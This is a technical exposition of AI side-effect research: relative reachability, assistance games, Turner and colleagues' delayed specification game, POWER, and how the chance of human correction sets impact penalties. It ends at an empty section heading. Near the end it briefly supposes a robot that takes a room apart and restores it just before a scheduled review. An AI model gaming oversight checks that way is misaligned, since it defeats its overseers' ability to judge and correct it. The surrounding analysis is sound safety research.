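The right-hand side is the loss that relative reachability penalises for one goal. For a given reference state, maximising the future-task value is therefore the same as minimising that loss. Naiff and Goel rewrite the value as γ^N′ · γ^max(N − N′, 0), so a delay reduces the value most for goals that would have been close by default. At γ = 0.9, an eight-step delay reduces it by 0.46 if the goal would have been two steps away, but by only 0.07 if it would have been twenty steps away.

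The two measures differ when outcomes are random. If the agent and the reference agent each have an independent 50% chance of reaching a goal immediately, and otherwise never reach it, relative reachability compares two equal averages and shows no loss. The future-task value is 0.25, whereas the reference agent alone would get 0.5.

Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that her earlier formula was intuitive but somewhat ad hoc, and that she found it reassuring to arrive at nearly the same measure from a different starting point. The derivation supports the way relative reachability measures deviation, but the designer must still choose the baseline policy.

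Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in their 2018 paper, but in their 2020 paper they run the baseline policy from the start of the episode. They changed their minds because of the example of the agent that opens a door to go shopping and lets in a wind that breaks a vase. When the baseline policy runs from the start, the comparison world has a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it.

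This choice brings back harmful offsetting, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues would leave that problem to the task reward, which could reward the agent for every step on which the vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Filan doubted that this would work for larger tasks. The point of curing cancer, for example, is that people live longer and do things they otherwise could not, and a designer can hardly write all of that into a reward. Krakovna had no good answer, and she also worried that a world in which the agent never acted becomes a less relevant comparison the longer the agent runs.

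### Results in gridworlds

The experiments used five small deterministic environments. Box was the same as in the 2018 paper. In Sushi, the route that disturbs the dish was now longer than the direct one, and in Vase, the vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. Two new environments, Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3, had two or three coins and as many boxes in the way. The agent could push these boxes into places from which it could not retrieve them. Coins disappear when collected, so the agent cannot complete this task without making irreversible changes.

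All the agents used Q-learning and learned the auxiliary reward as they explored, estimating it from a sample of ten future tasks. They also learned from experience what happens when they do nothing, and using a perfect model of inaction instead gave similar results. The exact agents stored a separate value for each state and goal. The approximate agents used a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a neural network that estimates the value of a goal from a given state. Each of the network's two parts had one hidden layer of 30 units, and the network trained on goals from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited.

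For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000. They kept the highest value at which an exact agent earned the full task reward, or a UVFA agent earned at least 90% of it. The discount rate was 0.99 for exact agents and 0.95 for UVFA agents. Most runs lasted 50,000 episodes, though the exact agents needed a million in Soko-coin. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other environments) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. Each average covers 10 runs for an exact agent and 50 for a UVFA agent.

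| Environment | Task reward only | Return to the starting state | Future tasks, exact, no baseline | Future tasks, exact, with baseline | Future tasks, UVFA, no baseline | Future tasks, UVFA, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
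| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The reward for being able to return prevented the side effect only in Vase, the one environment where the agent could finish its task without an irreversible change. It avoided interference in Sushi only because, as in 2018, the agent could never return to the starting state there. The reference agent made a difference only in Sushi, where the environment changes without the agent acting. The exact version with a baseline succeeded in all four environments where it could run, as the theory predicts for deterministic environments that the agent fully observes.

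The exact method ran out of memory in Soko-coin-3, so only the UVFA version could be tested. It reduced side effects from three per episode to about one in Soko-coin-3, and from two per episode to about one every two episodes in Soko-coin-2. The network made the method feasible in a larger environment but was less reliable than the exact version, even in Vase, where about one episode in eight still ended with a broken vase.

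## The 2022 model in which the true objective is revealed later

Krakovna and colleagues' agent knows its current task and is uncertain only about the next one. Turner and colleagues' 2022 agent has a single true objective from the beginning but does not know at first what it is. That objective determines the agent's reward at every step, including the steps before a human reveals it. If the owner cares about the vase, a robot that breaks it loses reward from that moment, although it learns this only later.

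Turner and colleagues call their model a delayed specification assistance game. It is a type of assistance game, a family of models mentioned in the first section.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a human and a robot who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a fixed parameter θ. Both know the distribution that θ comes from, but only the human knows its value. The robot tries to earn the human's reward without adopting the human's desires as its own. If it sees someone fetch coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

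In most assistance games, the robot updates its belief about θ after each human action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that this update depends on the human's whole policy. To interpret an action, the robot has to know what the human would have done with a different goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. After the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ is 1/6. The robot therefore expects 90 staples to be worth 75 and the mixed batch 50, so it makes staples.

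Because the robot will learn nothing more, its best policy is the one that maximises the mean reward under its belief, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove.

They also show that the human may have a reason to teach. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot expects the human to make whatever is worth most. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the human should make staples if only the first two items count. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the first two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

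Learning from behaviour makes these problems hard to solve. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They give efficient algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward the best pair of policies would get, and prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

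### The delayed specification game

Turner and colleagues simplify the human's part. The human can either do nothing or announce the complete reward function, and neither action changes the environment. The announcement comes at the correction time T, which is random and independent of the agent's actions. The agent knows how likely each value of T is.

Both players see the full state of the world at every step, and the agent knows how its actions change the world. Only the true reward function R is hidden from the agent. R is drawn from a known distribution D over reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. The game is therefore a POMDP only because R is hidden.

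Since T does not depend on the objective either, the human's silence carries no information. The agent's belief about R stays at D until the announcement at step T, when the agent becomes certain of R. The general belief update from the first section reduces to this single change.

Turner and colleagues give two everyday examples. An Uber driver without a passenger can wait where many likely passengers are easy to reach, and learns the destination when the app assigns a passenger. An empty restaurant can prepare for a range of orders around the time it expects customers. Turner and colleagues concede that their model of the human is simplistic, but think it captures many real cases.

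In 2019, Turner and colleagues described reward design as a repeated game with many rounds of correction. The 2022 model has only one round, and its correction is complete and always right.

After the announcement, the agent should therefore follow an optimal policy for R. The open question is what it should do before then. Turner and colleagues call this part of its behaviour the prefix policy, which can depend on the state but not on R, because the agent hasn't seen R yet.

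Having many possible objectives is much less of an obstacle here than in games where the robot learns from behaviour. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own had about 10^400. In the delayed specification game, D can cover every way of assigning numbers to states, but the agent needs only two averages over D, as the following derivation shows.

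### Reward before the correction and value after it

Suppose the correction comes at step t. The expected return splits into the steps before t and the steps from t onwards.

Before t, the agent follows the prefix policy, which cannot depend on R, so the states it visits are independent of R. The expected reward at step i is therefore R̄(s_i), where R̄ is the average reward function under D.

From step t onwards, the agent knows R and acts optimally, which is worth V*_R(s_t, γ). The state s_t is also independent of R, so averaging over D gives the average optimal value V*_D(s_t, γ). Rewards from step t on also carry the discount γ^t. Averaging over the correction time gives

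Expected return = E[ Σ_{i=0}^{T−1} γ^i R̄(s_i) + γ^T V*_D(s_T, γ) ]

The first term is the mean reward the agent collects before the correction. The second is how well placed the agent is when the correction comes, averaged over the possible objectives. Here the agent hears the announcement at step T before it chooses its action for that step.

Under R̄, the agent must find one policy for the average of the objectives, whereas V*_D is the average of the values the agent could get by using the best policy for each objective. V*_D can therefore never be lower than the optimal value under R̄. In the office-supply example, a robot that never learns θ makes the mixed batch, worth 50, while one that learns θ before it starts can expect 67.8. This gap is the value of knowing the objective, and it is larger in states from which the agent can still do many different things.

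The robot from the first section, which earns 1 per step on the far side of the room, shows how the two terms compete. Its direct route takes one step and breaks the vase, while its detour takes two steps and leaves it intact. The robot doesn't know whether its owner wants to keep the vase or wants it gone, and the two are equally likely. Each step with the vase intact adds 1 to the reward in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second. These cancel, so the mean reward depends only on the robot's position. Once across, the robot can break an intact vase in one step, but nobody can repair a broken one.

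With γ = 0.9, a robot on the far side with a broken vase has an average optimal value of 10, since it earns 1 per step under both objectives. With an intact vase, the value is 20 if the owner likes the vase. If the owner wants it gone, the robot earns 0 in the step in which it breaks the vase and 1 per step afterwards, for a value of 9. The average is 14.5, so having kept the vase intact raises the average optimal value at the time of the correction by 4.5.

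The direct route is worth 9 whenever the correction comes. The detour is worth 8.1 + 4.5 × 0.9^T for any correction from step 2 onwards:

| Correction at step | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 11.75 |
| 5 | 9 | 10.76 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.67 |
| 15 | 9 | 9.03 |
| 20 | 9 | 8.65 |

The robot should protect the vase if the correction comes by step 15 and break it if the correction comes later. The mean reward and the owner are the same in both cases. But when the correction comes after step 15, the robot discounts the benefit of having a choice so heavily that it no longer makes up for arriving one step late.

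If the correction never comes, only the first term remains, and the agent maximises the mean reward forever, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem. If the correction always comes at step 0, the agent never uses its prefix policy, so every prefix policy is equally good.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues state their main theorem with a rescaled version of V*_D that they call POWER. It comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who took up a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Average optimal value already measures something like this, but they saw two problems with it. It includes the reward for the current state, over which the agent has no control any more. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their definition removes the current reward and rescales the rest:

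POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The expectation is over reward functions R drawn from D. Without the current reward, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the reward per step that the agent can get from the next step onwards when it knows its objective.

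In one of the paper's examples, every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end must stay there, so its POWER is 1/2, the mean of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state, it can pick the better of two draws, and its POWER is 2/3. In a third case, the agent can stay or visit the second state, but it must return immediately after each visit. It can therefore collect a higher reward there only every other step, and its POWER is 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

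POWER changes little when the agent makes a move it can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.996, this bound is 0.004.

Rearranging the definition gives the conversion between the two measures:

V*_D(s, γ) = R̄(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) · POWER_D(s, γ)

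For the robot on the far side, POWER is 1.5 with an intact vase and 1 with a broken one. With R̄ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.5 and 1 + 9 × 1 = 10, as before.

Substituting this into the expected return, and multiplying everything by 1 − γ, gives the form in which Turner and colleagues state their theorem:

(1 − γ) · expected return = (1 − γ) E[ Σ_{i=0}^{T} γ^i R̄(s_i) ] + E[ γ^(T+1) POWER_D(s_T, γ) ]

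The sum now ends at T instead of T − 1 because it has to include the mean reward of the state in which the correction arrives. V*_D includes that reward, but POWER leaves it out. The two forms rank policies identically for γ between 0 and 1, and the form with POWER also has well-defined limits at γ = 0 and γ = 1.

### Special cases

If the mean reward is the same in every state, as it is when each state's reward is drawn independently from one distribution, the first term is the same for every policy. The best prefix policy then maximises E[γ^(T+1) POWER_D(s_T, γ)]. A designer who knows nothing about the true objective therefore gets an agent that only keeps its options open until the correction.

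The same rule applies at γ = 1, whatever the mean reward is. The factor 1 − γ removes the first term, because the steps before the correction are a vanishing part of an endless future. The vase example approaches this limit. For a general γ, the detour costs the robot γ in delayed reward and gains it γ^(T+1)/(2(1 − γ)) in options, so it is better when

γ^T > 2(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the detour is better if the correction comes by step 15, and at γ = 0.99, if it comes by step 389. At γ = 0.73, the direct route is better even if the correction comes at step 2, when the robot would arrive by the detour.

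If POWER is the same in every state, the second term no longer depends on the policy, because the agent cannot influence T. The best prefix policy then maximises the sum of mean rewards up to the correction. Turner and colleagues end this sum at T − 1 in their proposition but at T in their proof. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the proposition with T − 1.

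The decomposition shows that the proof is right. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or switch at each step. POWER is then equal in both, since the agent can go to the better state from either one and stay there. Let the mean reward be 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, and suppose the agent starts in A and the correction comes at step 1. A sum that ends at T − 1 contains only the starting state's reward, so it would make every prefix policy optimal. It omits the reward of the state the agent is in when the correction arrives. At γ = 0.9, this reward makes moving to B worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 more than staying in A. A sum ending at T − 1 would be correct if V*_D, rather than POWER, were equal in every state.

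At γ = 0, only the reward in the starting state counts. The agent cannot change it, so all prefix policies are optimal. They are also all optimal if both the mean reward and POWER are the same everywhere.

For a general correction time, the best action can depend on how many steps have passed, because the correction may be getting closer. A constant chance of correction at each step removes this dependence and turns the problem into an ordinary MDP.

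### A test in two gridworlds

The decomposition gives a way to grade any agent. One lets it run until a chosen correction time, then adds up the reward it has collected under the true objective and the best it could still achieve. Turner and colleagues call the result the delayed specification score. With a correction at step 10, it is

Score = E[ Σ_{i=0}^{9} γ^i R(s_i) + γ^10 V*_R(s_10, γ) ]

The 2022 experiments used two environments from 2019: Options, where the crate can get stuck in a corner, and Damage, where bumping into the pacing person removes them from the grid. Each episode lasted 20 steps. In 2019, reaching the goal ended the episode, but in 2022 the agent could stay there and earn reward at every step.

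The experiment compared two agents, neither of which saw the objectives that determined its score. The plain agent followed the optimal policy for reaching the goal. The other used attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the stepwise baseline, 20 random auxiliary reward functions and a penalty weight of 0.01. The goal reward now arrived at every step, so Turner and colleagues compensated by multiplying it by 1 − γ, which is 0.004 at their discount rate of 0.996.

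They used three sets of objectives. The first was 1,000 random reward functions, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. The second was a single hand-written objective, with a reward of 1 for being at the goal and −2 for having caused the side effect. The third was the negation of the second, so it rewarded the side effect and penalised being at the goal.

| AUP's score minus the plain agent's | Options | Damage |
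|---|---|---|
| Random objectives: share on which AUP was ahead | 78% | 49% |
| Random objectives: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random objectives: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Hand-written objective | 472 | 495 |
| Negated objective | −2 | −20 |

At γ = 0.996, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 250. Under the hand-written objective, rewards range from −2 to 1, so two agents' total rewards could differ by at most 60 over 20 steps. The differences of 472 and 495 are much larger, so the value after the correction must cover the whole discounted future, not only the ten steps left in the episode. These differences are consistent with an agent that loses 2 per step forever, which would lower its value by up to 500.

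AUP's advantage on the hand-written objective is unsurprising, as Turner and colleagues say, because they designed AUP to pass these tests. Its small loss on the negated objective is more informative. Pushing the crate into the corner is irreversible, but an agent that has left the crate alone can still push it there after the correction, and loses only the reward it would have earned for the side effect in the first ten steps.

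Combining the two results tests the theory without assuming which objective is right. Suppose the hand-written objective and its negation are equally likely. The mean reward is then 0 everywhere, so the score depends only on POWER at step 10. If the side effect hasn't happened, the agent can get 1 per step under the first objective and 2 under the second, an average of 1.5. If it has, the agent can get −1 and 2, an average of 0.5. The theorem multiplies this difference of 1 by γ^11/(1 − γ), or about 239. The measured averages are (472 − 2)/2 = 235 in Options and (495 − 20)/2 = 237.5 in Damage. The small shortfall is about what one would expect from the few steps the agent needs to change course.

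The random objectives fall under the same special case, because their mean reward is close to 0.5 in every state. Dividing the mean differences by 239 gives AUP a POWER advantage of about 0.065 in Options and 0.005 in Damage. The advantage in Options is sixteen times the largest change in POWER that a single reversible step can cause, while the advantage in Damage is only slightly larger than that change.

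When the true objective is random, then, the score in Damage hardly distinguishes an agent that has run into a person from one that hasn't. AUP was ahead on 493 of 1,000 objectives. Its large leads on a few objectives raised the mean above the median. Turner and colleagues were unsure why Damage differed from Options.

One possible explanation is that a state in Damage includes the person's position. While the person paces, the state changes at every step, so the agent can't remain in the state with the highest reward until the person is gone. This resembles the POWER example in which the agent can visit the better state only every other step. A random reward function gives no special weight to the person's presence, so losing the states that contain the person may reduce the agent's reward only slightly, and being able to stay in one state may make up for it. In Options, the crate doesn't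 move by itself, and pushing it into the corner removes many states in which the agent could have stayed.

Turner and colleagues concluded that their criterion agrees with the intuitive results of earlier side-effect experiments. Their results support this for Options under all three sets of objectives, but for Damage only when D contains an objective that mentions the person. A harm that leaves most random goals attainable has little effect on the score unless the designer includes an objective in D that accounts for it.

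The 1,000 objectives also make the test look larger than it was, because they are all used to score the same pair of agents in a given gridworld. They show how the comparison varies with the objective, but not how it would vary with a different room, discount rate or correction time. Each gridworld contains one planned side effect. Computing V*_R for every objective requires solving the environment exactly, which Turner and colleagues could do for these grids but not for SafeLife.

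The test compares two existing agents, and AUP scores higher than the one with no penalty, by a wide margin in some cases and barely in others. Turner and colleagues did not compute the highest-scoring prefix policy in either gridworld, so the experiment does not show how far AUP falls short of it, or whether that policy would avoid the crate and the person.

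## How the chance of correction fixes the penalty weight and the discount rate

The decomposition of the expected return holds for any correction time T. To turn it into a reward that an agent can maximise step by step, one has to say how likely each value of T is. Turner and colleagues take the case in which the human reveals the true objective with the same probability p at every step, starting with step 1. For the correction to come at step t, the human must first stay silent for t − 1 steps, so

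P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) · p

If the chance of correction at each step is p, the number of steps until correction follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The wait averages five steps at p = 0.2 and twenty at p = 0.05.

Under this assumption, their Theorem 2.9 turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP. Their Proposition 3.3 rewrites that MDP's reward as a task reward minus an impact penalty with weight p/(1 − p). A designer who can estimate p therefore doesn't have to search for the weight.

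### An agent that can wait or commit

A small example, not taken from Turner and colleagues' paper, makes the argument easy to check. A delivery van stands at a fork, K, with a parcel for one of two towns, A and B. At each time step it can wait or drive to either town, but the roads are one-way, so it can never leave a town. The true objective gives a reward of 1 for every time step the van spends in the right town and 0 otherwise. Each town is equally likely to be the right one, and the driver will learn which by phone.

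The two towns are alike before the call, so it is enough to look at A. At γ = 0.9:

R̄(K) = 0 and R̄(A) = 0.5

V*_D(K, γ) = γ/(1 − γ) = 9

V*_D(A, γ) = 1/(2(1 − γ)) = 5

A van still at the fork when the call comes drives to the right town and earns 1 per step from the next step on. A van already in A stays there, with a one-in-two chance that A is the right town. Driving to A early therefore gains 0.5 per step before the call and lowers the average optimal value by 4.

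### From a constant chance to an ordinary MDP

The derivation starts from the expected return for a given prefix policy, with each correction time weighted by its probability. Leaving out the expectation over states, this is

Σ_{t≥1} (1 − p)^(t−1) p · [ Σ_{i=0}^{t−1} γ^i R̄(s_i) + γ^t V*_D(s_t, γ) ]

Take the mean rewards first. The agent collects R̄(s_i) under the prefix policy whenever the correction comes after step i, so the term γ^i R̄(s_i) appears once for every t above i. Its total probability is

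p · [(1 − p)^i + (1 − p)^(i+1) + …] = p(1 − p)^i / (1 − (1 − p)) = (1 − p)^i

The chance that the human is silent for i steps is (1 − p)^i. Multiplying this by γ^i gives the mean reward at step i a weight of [(1 − p)γ]^i, so the discount rate falls from γ to (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues write this lowered rate as γ_AUP, shortened here to g.

The value after the correction has the weight (1 − p)^(t−1) p γ^t, which equals p/(1 − p) times g^t. Both parts now contain powers of the same rate, so one can add them step by step:

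Expected return = R̄(s_0) + Σ_{i≥1} g^i [ R̄(s_i) + (p/(1 − p)) V*_D(s_i, γ) ]

Multiplying everything by 1 − p does not change which policy is best. Nor does changing the term for s_0, because every policy starts there. Turner and colleagues replace that term with (1 − p)R̄(s_0) + pV*_D(s_0, γ), so that step 0 has the same form as the others. The result is

Σ_{i≥0} g^i R′(s_i), where R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV*_D(s, γ)

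This is the discounted return in an MDP with reward R′ and discount rate g. An optimal policy for that MDP is therefore an optimal prefix policy. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a bounded range of rewards under D, and p and γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The sum of g^i R′(s_i) is exactly the expected return in a slightly different game, in which the correction can arrive as early as step 0. At each step, the correction arrives with probability p, and the agent's prospects are then worth V*_D. Otherwise the agent collects the mean reward and the prefix continues. Moving the first possible correction from step 0 to step 1 rescales the total and changes a constant, but does not change the best policy.

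For the van, the theorem gives these values:

| At γ = 0.9 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the call | 5 steps | 20 steps |
| R′(K) | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| R′(A) | 1.4 | 0.725 |
| Prefix discount rate | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Total from waiting for the call | 6.43 | 3.10 |
| Total from driving to A at once | 5.40 | 4.73 |

The van should wait if p = 0.2 and commit if p = 0.05. Because it can never leave A, and because the choice at the fork is the same at every step, comparing R′(K) with R′(A) is enough. Waiting is better when

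pγ/(1 − γ) > (1 − p)/2 + p/(2(1 − γ))

Multiplying by 2(1 − γ) and collecting the terms in p reduces this to

p > (1 − γ)/γ

At γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11, so the van should wait if it expects the call to take at most nine steps on average. At γ = 0.99, this limit rises to 99 steps. At γ = 0.5 or below, the threshold is at least 1, so the van should never wait.

### The same reward as a penalty

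To obtain Proposition 3.3, Turner and colleagues pick any baseline policy and let s_i^∅ be the state it would have reached by step i. They subtract p times the average optimal value of that state from R′ at each step. The agent's choices have no influence on the subtracted amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Dividing by 1 − p then gives

R̄(s_i) − (p/(1 − p)) · ( E[V*_D(s_i^∅, γ)] − V*_D(s_i, γ) )

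again at the discount rate (1 − p)γ. This matches the general form of an impact penalty. The mean reward takes the place of the designer's specified reward, and the deviation is the average optimal value the agent has lost compared with the baseline. If the agent is better placed than the baseline, the deviation is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

If a correction comes at a given step with probability p, the penalty weight is the odds of a correction at that step, p/(1 − p). Relative to a baseline in which the van waits at the fork, being in A means a loss of 4 at every step.

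| At γ = 0.9 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Reward per step in A | 0.5 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.053 × 4 = 0.29 |
| Reward per step at the fork | 0 | 0 |

The choices are the same as before. The van is indifferent at a weight of 1/8, which corresponds to p = 1/9.

Unlike the weights that designers found by search, this weight does not depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward function in D by 50, the mean reward and the loss both become 50 times as large, and the best weight stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward in every state raises all optimal values equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't need a unit of impact, such as Scale or the paperclip device. Krakovna and colleagues had to search for their weight β because their model does not fix how much a future task is worth relative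 to the current one. In the delayed specification game, both terms measure reward under the same true objective.

### Two discount rates

The prefix policy uses the lowered rate (1 − p)γ, where 1 − p is the chance that the prefix continues for another step. The average optimal value inside the reward keeps the original rate γ because, after the correction ends the prefix, the agent continues to earn rewards under the true objective and no further correction is expected. In a process that may stop altogether, by contrast, any rewards after the stop are lost.

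A designer who used the lowered rate in both places would underestimate the value of the lost options. At p = 0.2, the average optimal value would be 0.72/0.28 = 2.57 at the fork and 0.5/0.28 = 1.79 in A, so the loss would appear to be 0.79 instead of 4. The van would then earn 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.30 per step in A, and it would leave at once even though waiting is better.

No other value of p would repair this. With the lowered rate in both places, the condition for waiting becomes

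γp² + 1 − γ < 0

The left-hand side is positive for every γ below 1, so the van would never wait, even if the call were almost certain to come at the next step.

Earlier versions of attainable utility preservation (AUP) used one discount rate for both the task and the auxiliary values. Applying Proposition 3.3 takes two rates, because a program has to compute the optimal values at γ first and then plan the prefix at (1 − p)γ. Lowering the rate without adding the penalty would only make the agent short-sighted. Researchers sometimes lower a discount rate for a separate reason, to limit estimation error.

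### Cost per step and length of the prefix

Raising p increases the penalty weight and lowers the discount rate, and for lasting damage these two changes largely offset each other. Suppose an action lowers the average optimal value by L from some step onwards. The agent incurs a penalty of pL/(1 − p) at each step, and at the rate (1 − p)γ these penalties add up to

(p/(1 − p)) · L / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

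The denominator equals p + (1 − p)(1 − γ). If 1 − γ is much smaller than p, the denominator is close to p and cancels the p in the weight, so the total is about L/(1 − p).

| p, at γ = 0.999 | Penalty weight | Sum of the discount factors | Total penalty for a lasting loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 L |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 1.25 L |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 19.6 | 1.03 L |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 91.0 | 0.92 L |
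| 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.50 L |

From p = 0.2 to p = 0.01, the weight falls to about a twenty-fifth, but the total falls by only a quarter, because the correction comes exactly once and leaves the agent worse off by L, whether it comes after five steps or a hundred. The factor 1/(1 − p) appears because Proposition 3.3 divides the whole reward by 1 − p. The total drops well below L only when p is about as small as 1 − γ, because many corrections then come so late that the ordinary discount reduces the loss.

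This matters to a designer who lowers the weight λ step by step, as in TurnTrout's procedure. A weight of λ corresponds to p = λ/(1 + λ) and a prefix discount rate of γ/(1 + λ). If the designer lowers λ and leaves the discount rate alone, the total penalty for lasting damage falls in proportion to λ, and at some weight a small one-off gain is enough to justify the damage. If the designer also raises the discount rate with each cut in λ, as the proposition requires, a one-off gain much smaller than L doesn't justify the damage until p is well below 1 − γ.

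The value of rewards that the agent collects at every step changes more with p. For the van at γ = 0.9, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the total mean reward in A, counted from arrival, from 1.79 to 3.45. The total penalty falls from 3.57 to 1.45, a larger drop than in the table because 1 − γ is not small compared with p here.

One can also use the formula to check the weight in Turner and colleagues' gridworld test, though they do not make this comparison. Their AUP agent had a weight of 0.01, and with the goal reward scaled by 1 − γ, staying at the goal forever was worth 1. The stepwise baseline penalised a lasting loss L only once, by about 0.01L. Proposition 3.3 gives the same trade-off between lasting reward and lasting loss if p/(1 − p) = 0.01, which means an average wait of 101 steps for correction. In the test, the correction came at step 10. An average wait of ten steps gives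 a weight of 1/9, about eleven times as large. The comparison is rough, because the correction time was fixed and AUP penalises gains as well as losses, but the experiment did not test the weight that follows from the theory.

### Why assume a constant chance

If p is constant, the agent's prospects don't depend on how long it has waited, just as with a constant chance of stopping. The optimal prefix policy can therefore be stationary, meaning that it depends on the state but not on the time step. Turner and colleagues point out that the geometric distribution is the only memoryless distribution over whole numbers of steps.

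Suppose instead that the van knows the call will come exactly N steps from now. Waiting is worth 9 × 0.9^N and driving to A immediately is worth 4.5, so the van should wait if N is 6 or less and drive to A otherwise. A van at the fork ten steps before the call should therefore drive to A, but if it is still there four steps later, with six steps left, it should wait.

Turner and colleagues also give a reason for choosing the geometric distribution when the designer knows only the average correction time. Of all distributions over the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on with a given mean, the geometric one has the greatest entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, so it adds the least information beyond the mean. Maximising −Σ P(t) log P(t) while holding the total probability and the mean fixed gives log P(t) = a + bt for some constants a and b. The probability therefore falls by the same factor at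 every step, which defines the geometric distribution.

A designer who expects a correction after m steps on average should therefore set p = 1/m. The two settings become

penalty weight = 1/(m − 1)

prefix discount rate = (1 − 1/m)γ

Deriving the penalty weight and discount rate from the chance of correction lets designers answer a question about their own working habits, which is easier than deciding how heavily to penalize each unit of impact. For m = 5, the penalty weight is 0.25 and the discount rate is 0.72. For m = 20, they are 0.053 and 0.855.

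The maximum-entropy choice still affects what the agent does, however. If the average wait is eight steps and the call comes at random with p = 1/8, the van should wait, because 1/8 is above the threshold of 1/9, but if the call is certain to come at step 8, the van should commit. The discount factor γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so early calls raise its average more than late calls lower it. At γ = 0.9, the average is 0.53 for random calls with a mean of eight steps, compared with 0.43 for a call at step 8. Spreading out the correction time therefore makes keeping options open more attractive, even though the mean is the same. A designer who reviews the agent every Monday should use that schedule rather than only the mean.

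### The gain in computation

Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard in general, as Turner and colleagues note, so it is at least as hard as Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problem. MDPs, by contrast, can be solved efficiently, in time that grows moderately with the number of states.

When p is constant, we first solve one MDP for each possible objective at the discount rate γ and average the optimal values to get V*_D. Because R′ contains V*_D, we solve the MDP with reward R′ last, at the rate (1 − p)γ. For the van, this means solving three small MDPs, one for each town and one for the prefix.

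This problem is much easier than a general POMDP because the agent's belief changes only once, when the correction comes. In a general POMDP, the agent has to plan for every belief its observations could lead to, and consider actions that gather information.

The theorem removes the difficulty that comes from hiding the objective, but two others remain. If D covers infinitely many reward functions, one cannot solve an MDP for each and has to estimate the average from a sample, unless D has some helpful structure. Krakovna and colleagues similarly estimated their auxiliary reward from ten sampled tasks. The number of world states can also be enormous, as in SafeLife, and then even a single MDP is too large to solve exactly.

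### Any distribution of correction times

The same derivation works for other correction times, although Turner and colleagues carry it out only for a constant p. The agent collects the mean reward at step i if the correction comes later, and receives the average optimal value if it comes at step i. So the expected return is

Σ_{i≥0} γ^i [ P(T > i) · R̄(s_i) + P(T = i) · V*_D(s_i, γ) ]

Dividing the second weight by the first gives the penalty weight at step i:

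P(T = i) / P(T > i) = h_i / (1 − h_i)

Here h_i, often called the hazard rate, is the probability that the correction comes at step i, given that it hasn't come before. The formula is p/(1 − p) with the constant p replaced by h_i. The discount rate from one step to the next is likewise (1 − h_i)γ.

If the correction is known to arrive at step N, the hazard is 0 before step N and 1 at step N. The agent incurs no penalty for options it loses before step N, but it must have recovered them by then. A robot that can undo its changes could take the room apart and put everything back just before the designer's Monday review. If the chance of correction were a constant p at every step, the robot would incur a penalty for each step on which the room was apart.

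When the hazard varies, the optimal policy depends on the time step as well as the state. The problem is still an MDP if the state includes a step counter. The counter enlarges the state space, but it doesn't make the problem as hard as a general POMDP.

### When p itself is unknown

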